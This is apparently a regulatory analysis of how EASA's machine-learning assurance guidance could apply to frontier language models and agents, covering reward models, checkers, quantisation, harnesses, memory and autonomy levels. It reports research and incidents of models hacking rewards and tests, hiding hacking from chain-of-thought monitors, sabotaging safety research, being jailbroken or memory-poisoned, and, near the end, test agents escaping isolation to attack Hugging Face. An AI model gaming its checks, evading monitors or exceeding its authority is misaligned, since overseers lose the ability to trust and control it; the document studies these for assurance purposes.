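EASA's list of disturbances to consider for LM-11 includes replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors and random starting weights. An applicant could train several reward models with different seeds and check whether they agree.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs could give very different scores to the responses an assistant writes after training against one of them. An applicant who checked the stability of reward models only on ordinary test pairs would miss this disagreement. The comparison has to use responses from late in the training run, so it cannot be completed before the run.

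Developers can also use the disagreement between reward models, for example by training against the lowest score that any of them gives. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with 25 per cent of the labels wrong. It practically eliminated the fall in the true score when selecting the best of n responses, and did the same for reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not remove it, because all the models sometimes shared an error. Their result is more relevant to an applicant, since reward models trained on the same raters' choices are not independent of each other, just as a filter built from the main model would not be independent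 of that model.

### Testing the checkers

A program that checks answers can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found tests that reject correct solutions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench problems and found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. If such a checker is used in training, rejecting correct work wastes effort, while accepting wrong work teaches the model something its developers did not want.

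Developers of frontier models have met the second fault in practice. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a reasoning model that discovered two tricks during training that worked on many coding tasks. One was to end the program early with a signal that meant success, before most tests had run. The team fixed the environments once they noticed.

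They also had another language model look for hacking. This monitor caught 95 per cent of the cases of the two tricks when it read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and 60 per cent when it read only the actions. The monitor's findings could become part of the evidence for a training run, though the W does not require them. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned hacking, it learned to hack without mentioning it. The monitor's findings therefore have to be kept out of the reward for the same reason that the test set has to be kept out of the training data.

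In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported hacking in released models too. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster and instead changed the timer. A likely reason for the difference in rates is that o3 could see the complete scoring code in the research tasks. An applicant who tested a model with hidden scoring could measure a rate of under 1 per cent and then deploy it where it could read the tests, for example as a programming assistant.

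Testers can search for hacking more directly by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks. This method is a good template for LM-10 because it turns a requirement ("do not tamper with the tests") into a measurement that needs no human judgement, but it covers only the hacking that the changed tests can reveal.

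An applicant could combine three tests of a checker used in training. Engineers would write wrong solutions that the checker must reject, find several different correct solutions that it must accept, and have experts read a random sample of the attempts it passed. If the experts found no hacking in 300 such attempts, the applicant could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of passing attempts involved hacking. Engineers would have to repeat the sampling throughout the run, since a trick can become common within a few rounds.

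### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking on coding tasks affects only coding, as an applicant might conclude. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in documents added to its training or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments known to be vulnerable to these tricks.

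The model learned the tricks, as expected. When it began to use them during training, it also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour, such as cooperating with people who had harmful plans. When asked to work on code for a research project about detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, although training had rewarded neither sabotage nor cooperation with harmful plans.

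The team then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave in some agentic tasks, so it would have passed verification based only on conversations. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the hacking.

A third remedy changed the instructions given during training but kept the same tasks, checkers and rewards. When the researchers told the model that using such tricks was acceptable in this environment, it still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. An applicant who recorded only the tasks, checkers and rewards would miss this change, so the wording of each environment's instructions should also be under configuration management.

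The study does not show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose vulnerable environments. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua et al., 2025) found a similar effect by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a poor poem that satisfied a flawed scoring rule. The model then gave some harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In both studies, the error appeared outside the area where the faulty reward applied, so after each training stage an applicant has to test more than the skills that stage was meant to improve.

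### Repeating the run

For LM-07, a developer can repeat a reinforcement learning run several times, as Daedalean did with its network, if the runs are cheap enough. DeepSeek said training R1 from V3 cost $294,000, including R1-Zero and creating fine-tuning data, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. The R1 training run accounted for about $82,000, so five runs would cost about $410,000. Other developers spend far more on this stage. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as using about as much computation as pretraining.

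Several runs are useful because reinforcement learning has a reputation for varying between runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained simulated robots ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. The averages of two groups of five runs differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. Reinforcement learning on language models may vary less because it starts from a strong pretrained model, but rare problems would still be hard to find. If a problem appeared in one run out of ten, five runs would miss it 59 per cent of the time, and the developer would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

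Repeating a run exactly is a separate problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings under which it should always have chosen the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers, because the number of requests that the server processed together changed the rounding, which occasionally changed a token. After the team rewrote the calculations to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A developer who did this during training, and recorded the seeds and the order of the data, could in principle repeat a run exactly. This would help engineers trace a fault, but it would not show what a different seed would have produced.

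For unsupervised learning, EASA suggests that the applicant label the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the original, and use it to help meet some of the later objectives. A frontier developer could try something similar after reinforcement learning by fine-tuning another model on the finished model's answers, as DeepSeek did to produce six smaller models from R1. This gives the new model a fixed training set that people can inspect and a loss that measures how closely it matches that set. But the method provides no independent source of correct answers. If R1 had learned a trick for earning reward, its answers might contain the trick, and the new model would learn it however well the data was documented.

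### One verification or one for each stage

DeepSeek's R1 went through pretraining and then four stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The W-shaped process has one learning phase, with one test of the trained model at the end. EASA's objective LM-06 covers changes made after training, but the only examples it gives are ways of shrinking the model, and a further training stage can change the model much more.

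Each training stage updates weights that also produce behaviour learned in earlier stages, and the new reward usually contains nothing that protects that behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), for example, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a common set of harmless instructions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from about 6 per cent to over 30 per cent.

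OpenAI had a similar experience with a released product in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with some users looked good. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Under LM-10, an applicant would need a test for each requirement, but this would have helped only if someone had written a requirement about flattery.

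Verifying only once, at the end of training, has the advantage of testing the model people will use. A test passed after the second stage doesn't show how the model will behave after the fifth. But if the final test fails, the developer has to find which stage caused the failure and may need to discard several stages of training. A final test may also miss behaviour that appears only in certain settings, as in Anthropic's experiment, where chat-like tests no longer detected the problem after later safety training.

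Repeating the whole W for each of the five stages would locate faults sooner but would multiply the cost. The earlier assumptions were 18,400 questions for a tolerance of one percentage point and $400 per question, so five fresh test sets would need 92,000 questions and cost about $37 million. If an outside group held one set and told the developer only whether each stage had passed, about 36,000 questions would be enough for all five stages and would cost about $14 million. The developer would then be unable to see individual scores or use the failures to write new training data.

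A sensible compromise would be to verify the finished model fully, run a small set of regression tests after every stage, and apply a separate, smaller W to each reward model and checker. The separate W matters because these parts never reach the customer, so testing the product's code would not reveal a fault in a discarded reward model, even though that fault may have shaped the product's behaviour.

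Safety engineers have proposed a comparable loop for smaller systems. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a hazard analysis method to reinforcement learning, using drone navigation and landing as its example. Analysts divide the task into subtasks, identify unsafe actions and how they could lead to a loss, and change the training to prevent them. They repeat the subtask analysis on the retrained drone until the remaining risks are acceptable for the mission. This is practical for a drone with a handful of subtasks, but the list of possible losses for a frontier model is open-ended, so developers could apply the loop only to chosen hazards.

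### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 listed no objectives for reinforcement learning. According to mefby, the first V of the W now covers data, scenarios and knowledge, and assurance depends on whether these are correct, complete and representative. "Scenarios" presumably refers to the situations in which a reinforcement learning system trains. EASA also renumbered the objectives by technology and phase, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes, so an applicant using the draft would not find LM-02 or LM-07 under those names.

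The industry standard, ED-324, is further behind. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the gap analysis for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027, six months after the standard itself. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules, which leave out reinforcement learning.

An objective about scenarios would suit the systems that aviation is likely to propose first. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that trains in a simulator over many thousands of episodes with a multi-part reward. Its behaviour is then frozen, and during a trial it recommends clearances to a human controller, who decides whether to issue them. Engineers could list the traffic patterns and weather that the simulator should cover and compare that list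 with records of real traffic.

In RLHF, the closest equivalent to a scenario is a prompt, and the raters take the place of the simulator. An applicant could show that the prompts were complete and representative and still have a reward model that overrated flattery. To cover RLHF properly, EASA would also need objectives for the reward, including ones on who the raters are, how much they agree, and how the reward model performs on responses the language model generates late in training.

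## Is the model in use still the model that was verified?

A frontier developer can freeze a model's weights after testing and still change how the model behaves, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits, moving the model to different processors, or giving it new instructions, tools or memories. EASA's implementation objectives cover model conversion and hardware changes fairly well. But its ban on online learning concerns weights, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from experience by writing notes to itself.

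### Rounding the weights

Daedalean had to fit a small network onto a flight computer, whereas frontier developers convert their models mainly to save money. The conversion, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 340 gigabytes at four bits, so the smaller version needs far fewer processors.

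Rounding often barely lowers a model's average scores, but it can undo a particular piece of training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied models that had been trained further to forget certain text, such as copyrighted books. With methods designed to keep the models useful, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. The extra training had changed the weights so slightly that rounding mostly removed the change. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart and training moves a weight by 0.005, the rounded weight stays the same about 95 per cent of the time.

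Under IMP-06, EASA expects the applicant to list in advance the properties that a conversion should preserve. The list should include things the model has learned not to do, because an applicant who listed only accuracy would miss it if rounding the weights brought back text the model was trained to forget. The safest approach is to round the weights and run the final tests on the rounded model. EASA encourages this by not requiring IMP-07, the comparison of the training and verification computers, if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

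### Different answers to the same prompt

The answers can also vary when nobody has changed anything. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Because of this rounding, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers when they ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

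Both are correct, but for an agent choosing between two commands, one different token could mean a different action. This makes it hard to set the tolerance that EASA asks for under IMP-01. For a runway detector, engineers can allow the converted model's corners to differ from the original's by, say, half a pixel. Text has no comparable distance, since "take" and "do not take" differ by two words but have opposite meanings.

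An applicant could instead require the converted model to have the same error rate, within a stated margin, for each kind of question. It could also remove the variation by rewriting the calculations, as He and colleagues did. In one of their comparisons, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failures on a larger scale. Anthropic runs its Claude models on processors made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equally good answers on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in its serving software made some answers worse.

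From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. A separate configuration error on Google's processors occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

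The third fault surfaced after a repair. The model calculated next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, had some of the steps done in 32 bits. Parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were running.

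Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials with small groups missed the problems. The company attributed this to noisy evaluations, Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls that limited what engineers could inspect. Averages would also have hidden the routing fault. If the wrong servers raised the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the overall rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points with 0.8 per cent of requests affected, and by 0.8 points with 16 per cent affected, both within the one-point tolerance used earlier. Comparing the two groups of servers directly, with about 430 questions each, would probably reveal the difference.

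IMP-08, which requires the applicant to rerun the test set on the inference model, would help only if the applicant ran it separately on every kind of server. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects an impact analysis after any change to the inference platform, and an earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Anthropic made at least three relevant changes in the last week of August. A developer working at that pace would have to automate most of the analysis. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is a good start.

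### Instructions and harnesses

The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness would presumably belong to EASA's AI/ML constituent, along with the model's pre- and post-processing. The harness is the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the model's earlier activity it has access to.

Changes to a model's instructions or the software around it can drastically change its behaviour. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

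The effect of a harness is clearest in tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. In Standard, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

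The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it scored only 17.5 per cent on the low reasoning setting. An applicant therefore could not safely estimate the results of one configuration from those of similar ones.

OpenAI had investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company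 has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

For a regulator, differences between the test harness and the product's harness matter most in tests for dangerous abilities. If an applicant tested a model in a harness that discarded its reasoning and found that it could not carry out a long cyberattack, the result would be little evidence about a product that kept the reasoning. Scores can also be reported without the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which TNW had also published, spread widely although the two scores came from different harnesses.

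### How a frozen model learns

A language model can learn from its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually translate it. For each new token, the model scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines information from them in proportion to these scores, a step called attention.

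A simple case shows how close this can come to ordinary training. Suppose a program has to learn a rule y = wx from examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). It starts with the weight w at zero and makes one training step of size η, which gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. Its prediction for a new x is therefore

ηx Σ xᵢyᵢ

A simplified attention step keeps its weights fixed. It scores each example by multiplying x by xᵢ, then adds up the yᵢ in proportion to these scores, which gives

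η Σ (x·xᵢ)yᵢ

The two methods give equal predictions. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, both predict 6 for x = 3. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues reported in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that small models trained on problems of this kind learned to do nearly this calculation. Researchers dispute how far it describes full-sized language models.

In-context learning can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a new harmful question. Five such conversations had no effect, but 256 consistently drew harmful answers.

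An agent's memory extends this learning beyond a single conversation. After a task, the software prompts the model to write down what it learned and stores the notes in a file or database. For each new task, the software finds the most similar notes and adds them to the prompt. The weights stay the same, but the model's answers now depend on what happened in earlier tasks.

### What accumulated memory does to an agent

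Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, described an agent as four parts that can each change with experience: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Freezing the weights keeps only the model from changing.

In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. It then received requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with these strategies in its context. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Some of the drop in refusals may have come from adding any long text about coding, whatever experience it recorded, but an applicant would have to deal with the drop in either case.

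The agent's experience here was ordinary bug fixing, so a reviewer might have found nothing to object to in its notes. Notes about customers may be just as difficult to review. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of them, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the company. For example, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been well received told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers designed the histories, the figure does not measure how often such histories arise in practice, but they reported similar results when they simulated whole interactions.

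They also tested learning that changes the weights, which EASA plainly excludes. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe on their tests, and one that they checked every ten training steps did so gradually. A computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. Memory and weight changes can therefore cause similar damage, although these experiments don't show which is worse.

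Attackers can write to memory too. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted records containing a trigger in the memories of three kinds of agents. The attacks succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on average with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned, and performance on ordinary requests hardly changed. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists several later studies of such attacks, including *MemoryGraft* (2025), which describes planting false experiences for an agent to retrieve in later tasks.

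### Whether the ban on online learning covers memory

The wording of Issue 02 allows an agent to have memory. It describes freezing a model as turning its weights into constants, and an agent's weights stay constant when it writes notes. The notes are part of its input, which the applicant can handle through the ODD. Ordinary avionics also keep records that affect later outputs. Daedalean's smoothing software combines each position estimate with earlier ones, and nobody calls that learning. A broader reading of learning could exclude every language model, since they all respond to their context. EASA cannot intend this if mefby is right that Proposed Issue 03 brings language models into scope.

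The purpose of the ban on weight changes in service suggests that it should also cover an agent that writes its own notes. Test results are good evidence only while the system behaves as it did in the tests. Changing the weights in service would undermine that evidence because the model would learn after the last test, from data that nobody had checked against the data quality requirements. Such an agent does the same. The calculation above shows that a frozen model can sometimes do exactly what a learning one does, and the coding agent lost nearly half its refusals without any change to its weights. The comparison with smoothing software is weak because that software stores only a few positions and soon discards them, and engineers can work out in advance every effect they can have.

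The FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI does not settle the question, because an agent with memory keeps learning in operation while the model inside it stays fixed.

The best answer is probably to separate learning within a task from lasting memory. Within a task, an applicant can limit the length and sources of the context, test the model within those limits, and start every task from the same verified state. Lasting memory changes that starting state. If an agent has 1,000 notes and the software adds ten of them to each prompt, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible selections, and tests with an empty memory cover none of them. EASA could resolve the ambiguity in "online learning" by defining it as any lasting change during operation that alters later behaviour in ways the applicant has not verified.

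### Keeping the deployed system under control

CM-01 puts data, models and tools under configuration management, and an applicant could do the same for everything else that shapes the model's behaviour.

| Configuration item | Example of a change | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rounding to four bits | Tests of every property on the IMP-06 list |
| Serving software | New compiler or routing rule | The same questions on every kind of server |
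| System prompt | One added sentence | Regression tests, including requests the model should refuse |
| Harness and tools | Keeping reasoning between steps | Tests of dangerous abilities in the new harness |
| Memory | A new set of notes | Safety tests with the notes loaded |

Developers already keep prompts and serving code in version control, so the main extra work is testing. The agent's memory is harder to handle because it changes without a release. Erasing it after each task would return the agent to its verified state but make it much less useful. As a compromise, the agent could propose notes, and the developer could test them offline and release the approved ones as a new version. This resembles the NPA's approach to models retrained offline.

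If notes have to take effect at once, the applicant can limit their number, delete them after a fixed period and test the agent regularly. In September 2026, EASA suggested that regulators ask how applicants detect declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests, so running it weekly would easily have revealed the coding agent's decline. Even a fall in refusals from 99.4 to 95 per cent would mean about eight failures instead of one. But if 100,000 customers each had an agent with its own memory, a weekly test would take 16 million runs, and another model would have to judge most of them.

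Applicants also need a way to make frequent changes without a new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices if the changes are planned in advance. In its 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and release them, and what benefits and risks they expect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients.

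EASA's guidance on reusing an approved model has a simpler version of this idea. If only the inference platform changes, EASA expects no new data collection or labelling, but the applicant still has to address any new requirements the change creates and verify the constituent's requirements again. A plan like the FDA's could go further. For the maintenance manual search, it might allow new editions of the manual, a different quantisation and small prompt changes, each with a test set and a maximum share of wrong pages. It could exclude switching to a different model or letting the program write answers in its own words. Mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data. An applicant could use these to run a changed version alongside the approved one before switching over.

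The developer of a general assistant could write a similar plan for changes to quantisation and serving software, because these are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged and the developer can check whether they do. Memory would be much harder to include, because its purpose is to change the agent's behaviour and the FDA's approach requires the manufacturer to describe each change in advance.

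## Which of EASA's AI levels fits an agentic system?

An agentic system can fall anywhere from Level 1 to Level 3 on EASA's AI scale, depending on what people let it do and how closely they watch it. An agent that works unattended for hours belongs at Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover. The AI levels describe how a person and a system divide decisions and actions. They are separate from assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

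### What the levels mean

In Issue 02, EASA started from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, who listed four kinds of work that people can hand to a machine: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. EASA also considered how much authority the end user (the pilot, air traffic controller or other person who works with the system) keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Level 0 in the table comes from EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference, and the other levels come from Issue 02.

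| Level | What the system does | What the end user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A | Helps a person take in or analyse information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Can cross-check every decision and stop every action |
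| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them fairly independently | Watches, and can step in on every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Can override it after an alert, when safety or security requires |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Takes no part in the operation |

According to mefby, EASA separates the levels in Proposed Issue 03 by whether a person deals with the system directly, who makes the decision, and how much authority the system has.

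In EASA's example of Level 1B, a system suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or changes it. At Level 2A, a system decides to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can still break off the approach. At Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot shares the flying. It might control the speed during a descent while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude. At Level 3A, one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight if an alert shows a problem.

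In EASA's terms, a system's allocation scheme is all the tasks it could ever receive, and its allocation pattern is the tasks it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The pattern is set in advance at 2A, while at 2B the person and the system can change it as they work.

The applicant must justify the level it chooses (CL-01) and assume the higher one if in doubt. It classifies the system by the overall task that the person and the system perform together. Classifying each small function separately could make the level too high. For example, a program that searches a maintenance manual picks its own search terms, but this does not make it meaningfully autonomous.

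### Four uses of one model

Suppose a software company uses the same frontier model in four ways.

| Use | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Programmer | Programmer | The programmer can ignore the answer | 1A or 1B |
| Proposing code changes for approval | Programmer | Programmer, or the agent after approval | Programmer, before each change | 1B or 2A |
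| Editing and running code under supervision | Programmer and agent | Agent | Programmer, at any step | 2A or 2B |
| Working unattended for hours | Agent | Agent | Someone who receives an alert, or nobody | 3A or 3B |

Explaining an error message is Level 1A, because the model only helps the programmer understand the error. Recommending one of three ways to fix it is Level 1B.

Proposed changes are harder to classify because EASA's wording is slightly inconsistent. In its overview, EASA says the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. In its detailed guidance, it allows some automatic action at Level 1 but places a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a decision that a person made. A programmer who copies a suggested line into a file is clearly using a Level 1B system. If the programmer clicks "approve" and the agent then edits five files, 2A is the safer choice, since EASA tells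 applicants to pick the higher level when in doubt. At that level, the programmer would need a way to stop the agent if it began to edit a sixth file.

An agent that edits and runs code is at 2A if the programmer checks each command, and closer to 2B if the agent chooses its own approach while the programmer watches. For 2B, EASA also expects the programmer and the agent to share an understanding of the situation and adjust the division of work as they go. A coding agent that writes out its plan and accepts corrections in plain language already does some of this.

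An unattended agent is Level 3A if it alerts someone who can stop it. If the programmer goes home and nobody receives alerts, the agent is Level 3B. Reading the results the next morning does not count as an override, because the agent has already acted.

The company might still argue for a lower level. If the agent works overnight on an isolated copy of the code and a programmer decides in the morning whether to use the result, a person makes the only decision that affects the product. This looks like Level 1B, except that the suggestion takes much longer to produce. The argument is reasonable as long as the agent can't affect anything outside the copy. If it has internet access or the company's passwords, it can do harm before anyone reviews its actions, and Level 3 fits better.

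### When a user changes the permissions

EASA gives each system one fixed level, set by the highest capability the system offers. An agent with an unattended mode is therefore at Level 3 even for customers who never turn that mode on. Users of coding agents can often switch off approval requests partway through a task, but this does not move the agent from Level 2 to Level 3, whereas a car's automation can change level during a journey.

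This is strict but sensible, because developers have to prepare their evidence before they know which settings people will choose. EASA uses the AI level and the assurance level to decide which objectives apply, and Issue 02 has no objectives for Level 3, so one optional setting could put an entire product outside the guidance. A developer who wanted approval at Level 2 would have to offer a version without that setting.

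The model has no level, since EASA classifies only complete systems. The same weights can be in both a Level 1 product and a Level 3 product. A customer who connects the model to new tools and removes the approval step has in effect built a different system.

### Whether people really oversee Level 2 agents

At Level 2, EASA assumes that the end user can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. Data from coding agents suggest that people often have this ability but don't use it much.

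In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone does not prove that they were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A user who refuses 70 at random will approve about nine of the harmful ones. A user who refuses all ten, along with 60 that are merely unhelpful, will have the same approval rate.

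An applicant could tell these users apart by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. If users refused all 59 planted requests, the applicant could be 95 per cent confident that they would refuse more than 95 per cent of requests of that kind.

Anthropic also studied how people's supervision changes with experience, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does between two user messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

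Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble. On EASA's scale, this would be a shift from the close direction of 2A towards the looser supervision of 2B. This is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure the problems that users missed. The data also come from one company's product, and most of its users are programmers who can read the agent's work. A customer asking an agent to manage a bank account may be much less able to notice a mistake.

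Checking every action takes too long in any case. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in eight hours. A person who needs 15 seconds to check each one needs 12 hours to check them all. If the agent waits for every check, its eight hours of work take 20 hours.

Intervening is also useful only if it can still change the outcome. A pilot can break off an automatic landing, climb away and try again, but a person overseeing an agent cannot unsend its email. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that about 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model made these judgements. At that rate, 10,000 agents each taking 1,000 actions a day would take about 80,000 irreversible actions daily.

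EASA acknowledged part of this problem in September 2026, when it wrote that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. By that standard, an applicant could not justify Level 2 with a stop button alone, and would also need trials showing that users notice problems and press the button in time.

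### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also exceed the authority people give them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

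The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI's test would presumably have been at Level 3, since nobody could have checked each action of 1,200 agents. But EASA's table classifies a system by the functions that people allocate to it, and nobody had assigned these agents to attack an outside company. Classifying the system correctly would have required more evidence before the test, but it would not have revealed that the agents might do this. The safety assessment would have had to consider separately what could happen if the agents left their isolated environment, because an agent that can run code may find a way out even if its developers believe they have closed every route.

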